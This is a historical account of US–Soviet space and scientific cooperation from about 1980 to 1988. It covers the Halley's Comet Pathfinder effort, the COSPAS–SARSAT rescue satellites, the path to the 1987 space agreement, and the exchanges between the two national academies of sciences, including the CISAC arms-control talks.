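The European Space Agency and Japan were also sending probes to Halley's Comet. In 1981 they joined NASA and Interkosmos, the Soviet body for international space work, in forming the Inter-Agency Consultative Group to coordinate their plans. The group was informal and rested on bilateral agreements. NASA had one with the European agency but none with Interkosmos, and the Soviet Union did not officially recognise the American role in the group.

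The group's most important joint task was called Pathfinder. The European probe, Giotto, had to pass within a few hundred miles of the comet's nucleus, its solid core, but gas and dust hid the nucleus from telescopes on Earth. The solution had several steps:

1. The Vega probes reached the comet first, on 6 and 9 March 1986, and their cameras showed the direction of the nucleus from each probe.
2. NASA's large antennas in California, Spain and Australia tracked the probes. Controllers needed the probes' own positions to work out where the nucleus was in space.
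3. The Soviet team sent its data quickly to the European agency, which used it to adjust Giotto's aim before the encounter on 13 March.

American data also helped Soviet controllers aim Vega 1, according to *Halley's summit*, a March 1986 editorial in The Christian Science Monitor. The data came from a spacecraft that had passed through the tail of another comet, Giacobini-Zinner, in September 1985.

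NASA took a similar approach at Venus, where the Vega probes released balloons into the atmosphere in June 1985. American scientists helped track the balloons by comparing signals received at widely separated antennas. The Office of Technology Assessment lists this as a US–French project and does not mention the Soviet Union as a partner.

### How the rescue satellites found a beacon

COSPAS–SARSAT, the most practical of the surviving projects, used satellites to find aircraft and ships in distress. The United States, Canada and France developed SARSAT, and the Soviet Union developed COSPAS. On 23 November 1979, four agencies agreed to make the two parts work together, according to *A little history*, published by the French space agency CNES. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan a month later, but the agreement still took effect in 1980.

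A ship or aircraft in trouble switches on a radio beacon, which transmits at a known frequency, f₀. A satellite passing overhead receives a slightly higher frequency as it approaches and a slightly lower one as it moves away. This is the Doppler effect, which also changes the pitch of a passing siren. If the distance between satellite and beacon is growing at speed u, the satellite receives a frequency of about

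f = f₀(1 − u/c),

where c is the speed of light and u is negative while the satellite approaches. For a beacon at 406 megahertz, the shift reaches roughly 9 kilohertz in each direction.

A ground station can work out the beacon's position from the way this frequency changes. The received frequency equals f₀ when the satellite is closest to the beacon, which shows how far along the satellite's path the beacon lies. The steepness of the change shows how far to the side it is. If the satellite passes at speed v and at a minimum distance d, and its path is treated as a straight line, the frequency at that moment falls at a rate of

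f₀v²/(cd).

The drop is therefore sharper when the beacon is closer. This leaves two possible positions, one on each side of the satellite's path. The Earth's rotation affects the signal slightly differently for each, and a second pass along another path can show which is correct.

The method works well only if the beacon keeps a steady frequency, because a drifting signal looks like a change in speed. Most existing beacons transmitted weak, unsteady signals at 121.5 megahertz, and the system located them to within about 20 kilometres. New 406-megahertz beacons, designed for satellites, reduced the error to about 2.5 kilometres. Canadian engineers worked out how to process the older beacons' signals (Cospas-Sarsat, 2010).

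The satellite could only relay signals from the older beacons, so it had to be in view of both the beacon and a ground station. It could store data from the newer beacons and send it down later, which made worldwide coverage possible with few stations. By 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union had three stations each, and Canada, France, Norway and Britain had one each. A station passed the position to a national control centre, which alerted the nearest rescue service.

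### What the system had achieved by 1985

The Soviet Union launched the system's first satellite, Cosmos 1383, in June 1982, a month after the space agreement lapsed. The first rescue followed on 10 September. The United States added its first satellite in March 1983, but it failed in June 1984 and had no replacement until December. For about half of the system's first two and a half years, only Soviet satellites were working.

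The satellites detected about 85 percent of beacon signals on the first pass, although the signals were no stronger than a garage-door opener's. The table gives the rescues up to 17 October 1984.

| Region | Aircraft incidents | People saved | Maritime incidents | People saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 | 85 | 23 | 71 |
| Canada | 22 | 47 | 2 | 7 |
| Europe | 10 | 22 | 19 | 77 |

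Including three hikers, the total was 312 people, and it reached about 374 by April 1985. Soviet satellites provided most of the information for these rescues, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984). The system's main weakness was false alarms, which made up 98 percent of alerts on the older frequencies. Faulty or damaged beacons often switched on by themselves. Controllers therefore waited for a signal on two successive passes and, where possible, checked with the coast guard or other services before sending rescuers.

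### Why leaving would have been expensive

COSPAS and SARSAT could each work without the other superpower's satellites, but a person in the water had to wait for a satellite to pass, and fewer satellites meant a longer wait. If the Soviet Union had left in the autumn of 1984, the other countries would have had no working satellite. The United States had the most people to protect, with beacons on more than 200,000 civilian aircraft and 6,000 ships.

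The Soviet Union had fewer lives at stake at that point. Its aircraft and ships did not routinely carry working beacons, and none of the people rescued came from the Soviet Union or its allies. By withdrawing, it would have lost the extra coverage that American satellites could give its merchant fleet in future. The greater damage would probably have been to its reputation, because a withdrawal would have endangered Canadians and Europeans as well as Americans. An American withdrawal would have caused the same kind of dispute with Canada and France.

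Staying in was also politically easy, because the arrangement gave security officials little to object to. The two sides had agreed on radio frequencies and coordinated their launches and orbits, but they exchanged no technology. They communicated mainly through messages between control centres and occasional planning meetings.

On 5 October 1984, agencies of the four countries signed a new memorandum in Leningrad to continue the service until at least 1990. *The International COSPAS-SARSAT Programme Agreement* names the signatories as the Soviet merchant marine ministry, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, Canada's defence department and the French space agency. The memorandum took effect in July 1985. Reagan's broader offers of June 1984 had produced no comparable agreement by then.

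The COSPAS-SARSAT project had been saving lives for almost six years before governments made a treaty for it in 1988. The Dutch government's edition of the treaty, *Verdrag inzake het Internationale COSPAS-SARSAT-Programma* (1988), still listed it as in force in December 2025.

### What had stopped

These projects covered only part of the earlier cooperation. The space working groups no longer existed, although some former members still met at conferences. Practical applications of space suffered most. No such project from the 1972 agreement was still running. The "cold line", a link that Washington and Moscow used to exchange weather-satellite data under a 1962 agreement, also ended in 1984.

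The lapse also came at a bad time for planetary science. American researchers at the 1984 workshop said that Soviet openness and the quality of Soviet data had been improving noticeably when the agreement ended. Soviet scientists had just begun to show the Americans their laboratories and instruments.

No official joint project had started since the agreement lapsed, but individual Americans had found places on Soviet missions, and NASA was seeking permission to join the Phobos mission. Most of the work that continued still came from plans made before 1982, which scientists could finish or repeat.

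By 1984 Soviet officials were saying that even exchanges between individual scientists could not last without an agreement between the governments. They had a reason to exaggerate because, according to a State Department report in March 1985, they privately wanted to renew space cooperation. The biosatellite flight of July 1985 and the encounter with Halley's Comet showed that some work could continue for years without an agreement. But American scientists agreed that what they could do without one was limited, and both scientific communities believed a new agreement would make their work much easier.

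The Office of Technology Assessment found it hard to judge how much of the framework for cooperation had survived. NASA and the Soviet Academy still had the institutions they needed, but some observers, including people at NASA, warned that once ties were broken, it was hard to keep them repairable. The later restart supported both points. The project list of the 1987 agreement, reproduced in *Cooperation in Peaceful Use of Space* (1987), again included the biosatellites and the exchange of medical data. But Reichhardt's *U.S.-Soviet Space Talks Open* (1987) reported that the two sides had to create five new working groups.

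## The space agreement of April 1987

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a new space agreement in Moscow on 15 April 1987, almost five years after the old one lapsed. American officials had been trying to restore it since early 1985. The Soviet government refused at first because of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile-defence programme that Reagan had announced in March 1983. The Soviet leadership changed its position in August 1986, and negotiators agreed on a text about eleven weeks later.

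### A request from Congress

Congress put the first formal pressure on Reagan. *Public Law 98-562* (1984) began as a resolution by Senator Spark Matsunaga, and both houses passed it within two days in October. Congress urged the president to renew the lapsed agreement as soon as practicable, keep pressing Moscow to accept the joint rescue exercise, and seek talks on other ventures in fields such as space medicine, planetary science and crewed flight.

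The resolution was only advice, since Congress wrote what the president "should" do. Congress warned in the preamble that the two countries could soon be in an arms race in space.

Reagan signed it on 30 October, a week before the presidential election. In his signing statement, published by the Reagan Library (1984), he called parts of the preamble "very speculative". But he said the United States was prepared to work with the Soviets on space programmes that benefited both countries.

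John Zimmerman of the State Department thought this statement could be useful. He wrote in his January 1985 memorandum that such statements led people in Congress and elsewhere to expect serious proposals soon. If the administration had to start meeting those expectations, officials could cite the president's words.

### The three options of January 1985

In the same memorandum of 16 January, now held at the Reagan Library, Zimmerman set out three ways to restore official cooperation. The first was to renew the old agreement. He thought this the most direct method, because one of its articles let the two governments add new areas of work whenever both wished. The rescue exercise, planetary missions and meetings of experts could all go ahead under the existing text, which needed only small updates. Renewal would also be the most striking step, and Congress and the Western public would easily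 understand it.

The drawback was that "The Agreement fell over Poland," as Zimmerman put it. If Washington renewed the same text, it might appear to have dropped its objections to martial law there. Zimmerman added that this could be an advantage if relations with Poland had improved enough, because renewal would send the Poles a useful signal.

Some press reports gave a different reason for the lapse. In September 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Meet on Space Cooperation* blamed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and dated the lapse to 1979, four years after the Apollo–Soyuz flight. But the agreement had been renewed in 1977 and ran until May 1982. The reporter may have confused it with the general exchanges agreement, which did end in 1979. Shultz also got the date wrong when he told Reagan in November 1986 that the old space agreement had expired in 1972, the year it was signed.

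Zimmerman's second option was a new umbrella agreement, which would have no connection with Poland. The administration could propose talks, announce them and then proceed at its own pace while NASA decided what it wanted. However, he expected the negotiators to produce nearly the same text as before, without the article on the docking flight.

The third option was to sign a separate memorandum for each project. This would let Washington move slowly and avoid the connection with Poland. Zimmerman summed up the disadvantage as "Agony". Each memorandum would give opponents another chance to stop the process, whatever the project's scientific value.

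Zimmerman thought that in the early 1970s the Americans had partly been giving the Soviets aid, for instance by teaching them how to dock spacecraft. The Soviet programme had since become stronger and more open, and both countries were short of money for planetary research. He therefore suggested emphasising uncrewed missions to planets, moons and asteroids, which both countries were planning anyway, instead of another joint crewed flight.

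He named seven subjects for joint work:

- planetary missions
- the American space telescope
- the solar wind near the Earth
- research on primates in orbit
- medical data from crewed flights
- asteroid missions
- radar maps of Venus

The agreement signed in 1987 covered six of them and did not mention the telescope, although it included other work in astronomy. American officials therefore had most of the scientific content in mind more than two years before the signing. (Thomas Simons, a senior colleague who reviewed the memorandum, suggested asking the Vatican about sending up Cardinal Glemp, the Catholic primate of Poland, as the first joint project.)

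Zimmerman warned that Moscow might reject all three options. Its reply to the rescue proposal had avoided the substance and complained that the United States was militarising space.

### An offer drafted for a speech

On 5 February 1985 Simons recommended a plan that combined the rescue exercise, a commemoration of the tenth anniversary of Apollo–Soyuz and renewal of the old agreement. He argued that joint planetary research had scientific value, and that offering to cooperate would help the administration answer Soviet criticism of SDI by showing its peaceful intentions in space.

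The State Department sent a proposal to Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, on 22 March. Reagan was due to speak to the National Space Club in Washington a week later, and the department wanted him to announce that he had proposed talks on space cooperation. Shultz would first give the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a non-paper, an unsigned note used to raise an idea informally between governments. The department reported that Soviet officials had privately expressed keen interest in renewing cooperation. It hoped to use this interest to get them to discuss the rescue exercise.

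On 25 March, McFarlane's staff asked the Defense Department, the CIA and NASA for same-day comments. The CIA received the request at 2.55 p.m. In *U.S. Soviet Space Cooperation* (1985), the CIA's executive secretary emphasised the danger that the Soviet Union would acquire American technology through any space cooperation. He also asked whether an offer might weaken the American negotiating position on SDI or help Soviet propaganda.

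The CIA also questioned the timing and suggested waiting if disputes over the Berlin air corridors and "the Potsdam affair" remained unresolved. The Potsdam affair was presumably the killing of Major Arthur Nicholson, an officer with the US military mission in Potsdam, whom a Soviet sentry had shot the day before.

The Defense Department thought cooperation might have promise but wanted to know what it would involve. If Reagan did raise the subject, officials there wanted him to repeat existing proposals and avoid an open-ended offer. In the State Department's draft, the talks would seek to expand cooperation to activities "broader in scope". The Defense Department changed this to building "on the current modest joint programs".

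Gilbert Rye, who handled space policy on the National Security Council staff, accepted that change and told McFarlane that none of the CIA's cautions were reason to stop the plan. He and Jack Matlock supported it. In his talking points, Rye wrote that the offer could be the administration's first major overture since Gorbachev took power two weeks earlier. He also noted that the Soviet Union had lost contact with its Salyut 7 space station and suggested that Moscow might welcome American help.

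In the speech on 29 March, Reagan defended SDI at length and spoke of space as an area of cooperation among "the free peoples of this planet", but he did not make the offer or propose talks with Moscow (Reagan Library, 1985). The White House had prepared a memorandum telling Shultz that the president had approved the non-paper, but the memorandum is undated and does not establish that Shultz delivered the non-paper. Nicholson's death five days before the speech may have made an overture unattractive.

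### The refusal over SDI

The administration tried again in July 1985. The White House gave Shultz another non-paper for his meeting with Shevardnadze, the new Soviet foreign minister, in Helsinki on the 31st. It is in the Reagan Library's *Science/Space, etc* file, and suggested talks on the rescue exercise and on renegotiating the agreement that had expired in 1982. An American delegation would be available from mid-August.

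Of the agencies consulted, only the Defense Department objected. Rye and Matlock called its reasoning "extremely weak and overly bureaucratic". They noticed that an executive secretary had signed the comments, not the secretary of defense or his deputy, and took this to mean the department's leaders did not feel strongly. They thought they could meet its concerns by choosing the negotiating team and drafting carefully. McFarlane told Shultz he wanted to organise the delegation himself if Moscow agreed to talks.

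Moscow rejected the proposal in 1985. In a paper from early 1986, in the Reagan Library's *US-USSR Bilateral* file, State Department officials described the rejection as part of the Soviet campaign against SDI. They also reported that some Soviet scientists had called the refusal political and still wanted to work with Americans.

State Department officials valued an agreement partly because it would weaken the Soviet claim that Washington was militarising space. Soviet officials could presumably see this too, and they refused the offer to keep a useful argument, even though they wanted the scientific benefits. The Geneva summit in November 1985 did not change their position.

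The State Department then looked for another approach, and in the early 1986 paper its officials recommended new agreements on space, transportation and basic science. They preferred to renegotiate the space agreement completely rather than revive the old text, because both technology and politics had changed. They also expected the administration to move slowly even with political support. The administration was still having trouble with the programmes announced at Geneva, so they hoped a summit announcement would force decisions.

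### The Soviet decision of August 1986

Soviet officials had begun their own review by then. On 9 January 1986 the Communist Party's Central Committee asked the foreign ministry, the Academy of Sciences and the bodies responsible for rockets and military industry to consider large-scale space cooperation with the United States. They reported almost seven months later, on 30 July.

Their recommendation appears in the CPSU Central Committee's *On cooperation with the USA in the field of peaceful space exploration* (1986), translated by the National Security Archive. They proposed inviting the Americans to resume work in space physics, meteorology, biology and medicine, and on satellites for search and rescue. They also suggested carrying instruments on each other's crewed spacecraft and coordinating the Mars missions each country was planning. A joint mission to bring Martian soil to Earth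 might follow in the late 1990s.

They advised against proposing a joint crewed flight to Mars, which they considered too complex and expensive for the time being. They supported the US Senate's suggestion to make 1992 an international space year, noting that the year would mark the 500th anniversary of Columbus's voyage and the 75th of the October Revolution.

Neither the recommendation nor the resolution that followed set any condition about SDI. Shevardnadze and the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, both signed the recommendation. Sokolov's support matters because the Soviet military had the most obvious reason to insist on the old condition.

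The party leadership approved the plan on 16 August 1986 and told the foreign ministry to raise it with the Americans while preparing for the next meeting of foreign ministers. The month is illegible on the voting sheet, but the archive dates the file to August, which fits the rest of the papers. The sheet lists twelve leaders, and the eight legible votes are all in favour.

The papers record the decision but not the argument that led to it. Gorbachev had not accepted SDI, and his demand for limits on it was the main reason he and Reagan failed to agree on nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in October. The Soviet leadership had therefore separated civilian space research from the dispute over missile defence, which it continued elsewhere. This change was narrower than a general improvement in relations, but it was enough to let the space talks begin.

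### From secret talks to an agreed draft

In September 1986 Lew Allen, director of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, led a ten-man delegation to Moscow for two days of secret talks at the Academy of Sciences. The talks covered life sciences, astronomy, astrophysics, and the study of the Sun and the Earth. Burton Edelson of NASA told the Los Angeles Times that the aim was to identify areas of common interest in case space cooperation came up at a summit. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, had recently indicated that Moscow no longer required a halt to SDI research.

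Relations were tense at the time. The Soviet authorities had arrested an American reporter, Nicholas Daniloff, and moved him from prison to the US ambassador's custody on the day the space officials met. Neither government cancelled the talks over the case.

The delegations held formal negotiations in Washington in October and agreed on a draft on the 30th, less than three weeks after the failure at Reykjavik. Shultz told Reagan on 5 November that the Soviet decision to drop the SDI condition had made this possible. He also traced the agreement to Reagan's 1984 proposal. This gave the proposal too much credit, since it was for a single rescue exercise that the draft did not include.

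The American delegation, led by Assistant Secretary of State John Negroponte, reflected the earlier dispute over technology. It included Stephen Bryen, the Defense Department's senior official for trade security, and a Commerce Department official responsible for trade controls. Rye and Matlock had suggested using the choice of negotiators to address the Defense Department's concerns, and the department's representatives helped write the agreement.

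Zimmerman, by then the science counsellor at the American embassy in Moscow, and several other negotiators already knew the subject well. The Soviet team included Oleg Gazenko, who had kept the joint biosatellite flights going, and Valery Barsukov, director of a geochemistry institute. These negotiators probably helped the two sides agree quickly on a list of projects, although nothing they had done earlier had persuaded Moscow to start negotiating.

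The space agreement was well ahead of the other lapsed agreements. Reagan and Gorbachev had approved a programme of work on bilateral agreements at Reykjavik. In late October, the State Department was still proposing preliminary meetings on transportation, energy and basic science. Moscow sent its first suggestions for what new transportation and energy agreements might cover on 30 October, the day the space negotiators finished.

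The draft then went unsigned for five and a half months. Both governments had to review it, but the final version differed only in a few words of legal form, such as "hereinafter" for "herein". The ministers signed it during Shultz's visit to Moscow the following April. The reason for the delay is unclear. The review may have taken that long, or the governments may have wanted to save the signing for a high-level meeting.

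### What the two governments agreed to

Shultz and Shevardnadze (1987), in *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, committed their governments to cooperation in five fields of space science. A joint working group would handle each one:

- exploration of the solar system
- space astronomy and astrophysics
- earth sciences
- solar–terrestrial physics, the study of how the Sun affects the Earth's surroundings
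- space biology and medicine

The working groups were to start with an attached list of sixteen projects. The governments could add to the list in writing, without renegotiating the agreement. Both governments had to approve any recommendation from a working group, and the agencies in charge had to report the result to each other within three months.

The agreement took effect on signature and ran for five years. The governments could extend it for further five-year periods by exchanging notes, and either could end it with six months' notice. Because its term was fixed, it could lapse as the 1972 agreement had.

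The agreement took the form of Zimmerman's second option, a new umbrella agreement, but its project list partly served the purpose of his third. It was narrower than the 1972 agreement, whose text he had expected it to repeat almost unchanged. The 1972 agreement had included a joint crewed flight and practical uses of space such as weather forecasting. The new one covered only space science and had no joint crewed mission. It also omitted the search-and-rescue work that Soviet officials had suggested in July 1986, which was already continuing under the four-country COSPAS–SARSAT arrangement.

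### How the text dealt with technology transfer

The narrow scope also helped with the main American objection, which was that cooperation might transfer technology to the Soviet Union. The Office of Technology Assessment had predicted in July 1985 that this worry would accompany cooperation at any scale. Most people agreed that the United States should keep militarily sensitive technology and know-how from the Soviet Union, but it was hard to settle what counted as sensitive, who should decide, and how well anyone could protect it in a particular project.

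Strict controls also had drawbacks. Soviet scientists were doing innovative work in some areas of space research that the American programme did not always cover. Other Western countries, including France, were already working with them, so the United States might isolate itself from its partners if it tried to control every exchange of information.

In early 1986, State Department officials also replied that Soviet scientists already had wide access to American research through private exchanges, while American scientists often showed little interest in visiting the Soviet Union. An official agreement, they argued, would let Washington supervise more of the contact and ask for equal access. This answered the objection only in part, because the private exchanges would continue alongside any official programme.

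The agreement met the concern in three main ways. All exchanges of information and equipment had to comply with each country's laws, including US export controls. Washington had to approve each recommendation from the working groups. And most projects involved little hardware, since ten of the sixteen provided for exchanges of scientific data. But the text allowed exchanges of scientific equipment "where appropriate", so the Defense Department could still expect disputes over particular instruments.

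### How much the agreement inherited

The working groups of 1987 only partly matched those of 1971. Space biology and medicine had a group of the same name in both years. The 1971 group on near-Earth space, the Moon and the planets had covered much of what now fell under solar system exploration and solar–terrestrial physics, and the earth sciences group roughly succeeded the one on the natural environment. The two groups on weather satellites and meteorological rockets had no successor. The astronomy and astrophysics group was new.

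The project list is a better measure. The table sorts the sixteen projects by their links to earlier work. Some of the placements are debatable, particularly in the last row.

| Link to earlier work | Projects on the 1987 list | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Continued work still active in 1982–86 | Venus surface data; biosatellites; medical data from crewed flights; changes in metabolism during space flight | 4 |
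| Returned to joint work of the 1970s | Data on lunar materials, meteorites and cosmic dust; a new edition of a joint textbook on space biology and medicine | 2 |
| Applied methods used with the Vega probes to new missions | Coordination of Mars and asteroid missions; tracking by NASA's antennas; places for scientists on each other's missions | 3 |
| New, or only loosely linked to earlier work | Mars landing sites; radio astronomy; gamma-ray, X-ray and submillimetre astronomy; gamma-ray bursts; solar–terrestrial missions; global environmental change; joint biomedical experiments | 7 |

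On this count, the two governments inherited six of the sixteen projects directly. Another three were based on methods from the Vega mission, bringing the total to nine. Four of the five projects in biology and medicine had clear predecessors, the most of any field, while almost all the astronomy projects were new.

The inherited projects gave the negotiators material both sides already understood and made the agreement less dependent on new money. But most of this work had been available throughout 1985, when Moscow was refusing to negotiate. The inherited projects can help explain why the drafting was quick, but not why it began in 1986.

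### The first results

The working group on space biology and medicine was the first to meet, for six days in Moscow in the summer of 1987. Reichhardt reported that its members tentatively agreed to exchange data and to update the joint textbook. They also formed a subgroup on the search for life beyond the Earth and confirmed that American experiments would fly on a Soviet biosatellite that autumn. The satellite, Cosmos 1887, launched on 29 September.

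That flight came too soon after the agreement to be a result of it. The biosatellites had flown in 1983 and 1985 without any space agreement, and preparing the next flight would have taken more than the five months since April. The subgroup on extraterrestrial life is better evidence of the agreement's effect, because it gave scientists from both countries an official place to plan new projects.

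In December, officials in Moscow signed an accord on exchanging data from uncrewed missions to Mars and Venus. Samuel Keller of NASA, who had helped negotiate the 1986 draft, saw a strong possibility that each country would put experiments on the other's spacecraft. Five American scientists were to take part in the Soviet mission to the Martian moon Phobos in July 1988, and the two sides were considering doubling that number. The Los Angeles Times' *Pact Furthers U.S.-Soviet Plans to Explore Mars* reported that, according to Barsukov, the Soviets wanted to assign ten of their own scientists to NASA's Mars Observer. These were official places, unlike the ones Americans had obtained on the Vega mission.

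The scientific return from Mars was disappointing, for reasons that had little to do with diplomacy. Controllers lost one Phobos probe on the way to Mars in 1988 and the other in March 1989, after it had sent back some data but before it could release its landers. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, just before it was due to enter orbit, and the Soviet-led Vesta mission to the asteroids never flew. Three of the sixteen projects depended on these missions.

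The two governments revised the agreement on 31 May 1988, during Reagan's visit to Moscow, according to *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1987), a copy of the text kept by the Japanese space agency, JAXA. They added provisions for flying scientific instruments on each other's spacecraft and exchanging studies of future uncrewed missions. JAXA describes the revised version as not in force. Even so, the two sides had agreed to widen the programme after little more than a year, without having to negotiate a new umbrella agreement.

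### How long the restart took

How long the restart took depends on where the count begins. The table gives the time, to the nearest half month, from several possible starting points to the agreed draft of 30 October 1986 and to the signing on 15 April 1987.

| Starting point | Months to agreed draft | Months to signing |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse of the old agreement, 24 May 1982 | 53 | 58.5 |
| Public Law 98-562, 30 October 1984 | 24 | 29.5 |
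| Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader, 11 March 1985 | 19.5 | 25 |
| Non-paper prepared for Helsinki, 31 July 1985 | 15 | 20.5 |
| End of the Geneva summit, 21 November 1985 | 11.5 | 17 |
| Central Committee's instruction, 9 January 1986 | 9.5 | 15 |
| Soviet decision to invite the Americans, 16 August 1986 | 2.5 | 8 |

The last row is the closest measure of how quickly cooperation could restart once both governments wanted it. Washington had been ready to negotiate since at least July 1985, so the Soviet decision removed the remaining political obstacle. The first working group still did not meet until about a year after that decision.

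Gorbachev's arrival may have been necessary for an agreement, but it did not produce one quickly. He had been in power for seventeen months before the Soviet leadership dropped its condition, and his government turned down an American offer during that time. The seven-month Soviet review also suggests that part of the delay came from ordinary consultation among ministries, the same kind of delay that State Department officials feared on their own side.

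## The two academies of sciences, 1980–1988

The US National Academy of Sciences and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed a new cooperation agreement on 1 April 1986, a year before their governments signed one on space. The American academy is a private organisation that advises the US government, while the Soviet Academy was a state body with its own research institutes. In 1980 the American academy froze part of their exchange programme in protest at the treatment of the physicist Andrei Sakharov, and it ended the freeze while he was still in exile.

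### What the American academy stopped

Sakharov had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975 for his human rights work. In January 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviet government banished him to Gorky, a city closed to Westerners. The government announced his release in December 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sakharov Exile Ends; He'll Return to Post in Moscow*. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the fullest history of the exchanges, wrongly puts the banishment in 1979 and the return in about 1988.

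Philip Handler, the American academy's president, explained its policy to Congress on 31 January 1980 (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange*, 1980). The academy would defer all joint seminars but let individual visits continue, leaving each American scientist to decide whether to go. When one scientist asked Handler what he would do, he answered that he would stay at home. He preferred that Soviet officials hear such refusals from individual scientists rather than through a US government order.

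Handler wanted to keep the structure of the exchanges so that Americans could later "turn the system back on again as readily as possible".

The academy's council formalised the policy in February, voting 10 to 3 to suspend all joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives for six months, according to Nature's *US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union* (1980). Some of the three opponents reportedly wanted tougher measures, such as a full year's suspension. The first meeting cancelled was a laser conference at the University of Arizona, due in early March with 20 American and 15 Soviet scientists. Three others followed. The council telegraphed Moscow that it hoped circumstances would soon allow it to restore the full programme.

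It extended the suspension instead, and kept it until 1985. The two-year agreement behind the exchanges expired in the meantime, and the academies did not renew it. Its oldest activity was individual visits, and the academies extended that part informally from year to year, according to Physics Today's *US and Soviet academies sign agreement* (1986).

Visits fell from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s, mostly for reasons other than the academy's protests. The National Research Council attributes the fall to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, the US government agency that paid for the visits. Handler's testimony supports this. He put the level at 100 person-months in January 1980, so more than half of the fall came before the academy made any protest. In 1983, 26 Americans went to the Soviet Union and 13 Soviet scientists came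 to the United States, Physics Today reported in March 1988. Tighter American visa rules may explain part of the difference.

### Boycott or contact

The chemist Paul Flory, a Nobel laureate at Stanford University, told the same hearing that Soviet officials ignored protests but responded to boycotts. In 1978 he had written repeatedly to Anatoly Aleksandrov, president of the Soviet Academy, about the arrests of scientists such as the physicist Yuri Orlov, and received no answer. He then threatened to withdraw from a conference in Tashkent, where he was due to give the opening lecture. Organisers telephoned from Moscow, and the Soviet Academy's first vice-president came to see him at Stanford, where he offered every inducement he could think of but refused to help the imprisoned scientists. Flory and seven other Americans who were due to give main lectures stayed away.

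Flory had also worked with a group that persuaded about 2,400 scientists to refuse or sharply limit joint work with the Soviet Union. Pravda, the party newspaper, attacked such protests in a long article in April 1979. Flory thought Soviet officials were sensitive to boycotts because Soviet science relied on foreign research for new ideas and because a trip abroad was the reward Soviet scientists wanted most.

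Flory's examples show that a boycott could get Moscow's attention, but not that it could free anyone. In January 1980, eighteen months after Flory's threat, members of Congress wrote of reports that Orlov was in a punishment block on a reduced diet. Flory wanted scientific relations to continue, but he wanted Americans to insist that both sides choose participants on scientific merit, that invited guests be free to come, and that secret police stay away from meetings.

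Handler argued that boycotts and contact could support each other. When he met Soviet colleagues, he could point to the scientists who had stayed at home, but somebody had to attend the meetings to deliver the message. He and Flory joined the American delegation to a 35-nation scientific forum in Hamburg that February, although some colleagues had urged them to boycott it. The delegates agreed on a final statement that called respect for human rights one of the foundations of better cooperation but did not mention Sakharov.

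Handler also had weaker evidence from 1973. When Soviet officials first threatened Sakharov that year, Handler warned the Soviet Academy that harassing him could ruin the growing exchanges between the two countries. He believed the warning had given Sakharov a little protection. If so, it worked because the programme was still running and the Americans could threaten to stop it. The American academy had much less left to threaten after it suspended its workshops.

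Some officials in the Reagan administration wanted fewer exchanges for a different reason. In 1984 the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, compared Soviet researchers at American centres to a Trojan horse. A panel set up by the academy had studied the risk in 1982. It acknowledged that the Soviet Union had sometimes used the academies' exchanges to gather information outside the agreed subjects, but found that universities and open scientific communication accounted for an insignificant share of the technology Moscow acquired. The academy had an interest in the second finding.

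### The talks that the academy exempted

The academy made one exception to the freeze on new initiatives, for talks about nuclear weapons. In September 1979, three months before the invasion of Afghanistan, Handler and Aleksandrov had tentatively agreed in Moscow to set up a working group on arms control.

Such talks had an older model in the Soviet–American study group on disarmament that the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty chaired from 1963 to 1975, which first met off the record in June 1964, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control*. The physicist Richard Garwin, who took part in both groups, remembered the new one in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) as the direct successor of Doty's, with Doty among its founders and a private donor paying for it.

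The National Academy created its Committee on International Security and Arms Control in May 1980, three months after it suspended the workshops. The committee had 16 members under Marvin Goldberger, president of the California Institute of Technology. The Soviet Academy later formed a counterpart, and the two committees together became known as CISAC.

The Americans proposed joint talks in June and again in August. The Soviet Academy needed the Communist Party's permission, and its request is in the CPSU Central Committee's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (1980). In it, the Soviet Academy described the talks as a way to discuss security and send recommendations to both governments without much publicity. It also reported that Thomas Malone, who handled the American academy's foreign relations, saw the talks as one way to restore the meetings his side had broken off.

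On 16 December 1980 five Central Committee secretaries, including the party's chief ideologist, Mikhail Suslov, approved preliminary talks for the following month and told the Academy to submit its delegates' names and instructions for approval. Talks between well-informed people who do not speak for their governments are called track-two dialogue. The term fits the American members better than the Soviet ones, whose instructions needed party approval. But the party's involvement also made it likely that what the Americans said would reach people with power.

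The two groups held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and their first regular session in January 1982, a month after martial law began in Poland. The talks went ahead even though the US government was then preparing to let three scientific agreements lapse, and they continued after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

Both academies had reasons to protect CISAC. Leading American members feared nuclear war and considered the talks too important to suspend in protest. The meetings were also small and closed, so they gave the Soviet Academy little of the public recognition that a joint conference would have. The Soviet Academy, for its part, had in them a way back to the wider programme.

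CISAC was the only regular forum in which the two academies discussed matters such as nuclear weapons, but it was not the only channel between the two countries. Individual visits continued, and the governments held nuclear arms talks in Geneva for part of the period. The National Academies, now the parent body of the American committee, therefore exaggerate when they describe CISAC as communication at a time when no other channel existed.

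The talks may have influenced Soviet policy as early as 1983. Early that year Garwin and others discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons with Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy. In August the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing such weapons. The American physicist Frank von Hippel wrote in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that these discussions had helped persuade it. He knew Velikhov well, so his account is informed but not neutral. Reagan had announced SDI five months before the Soviet decision, which gave Moscow another reason to want limits on weapons in space.

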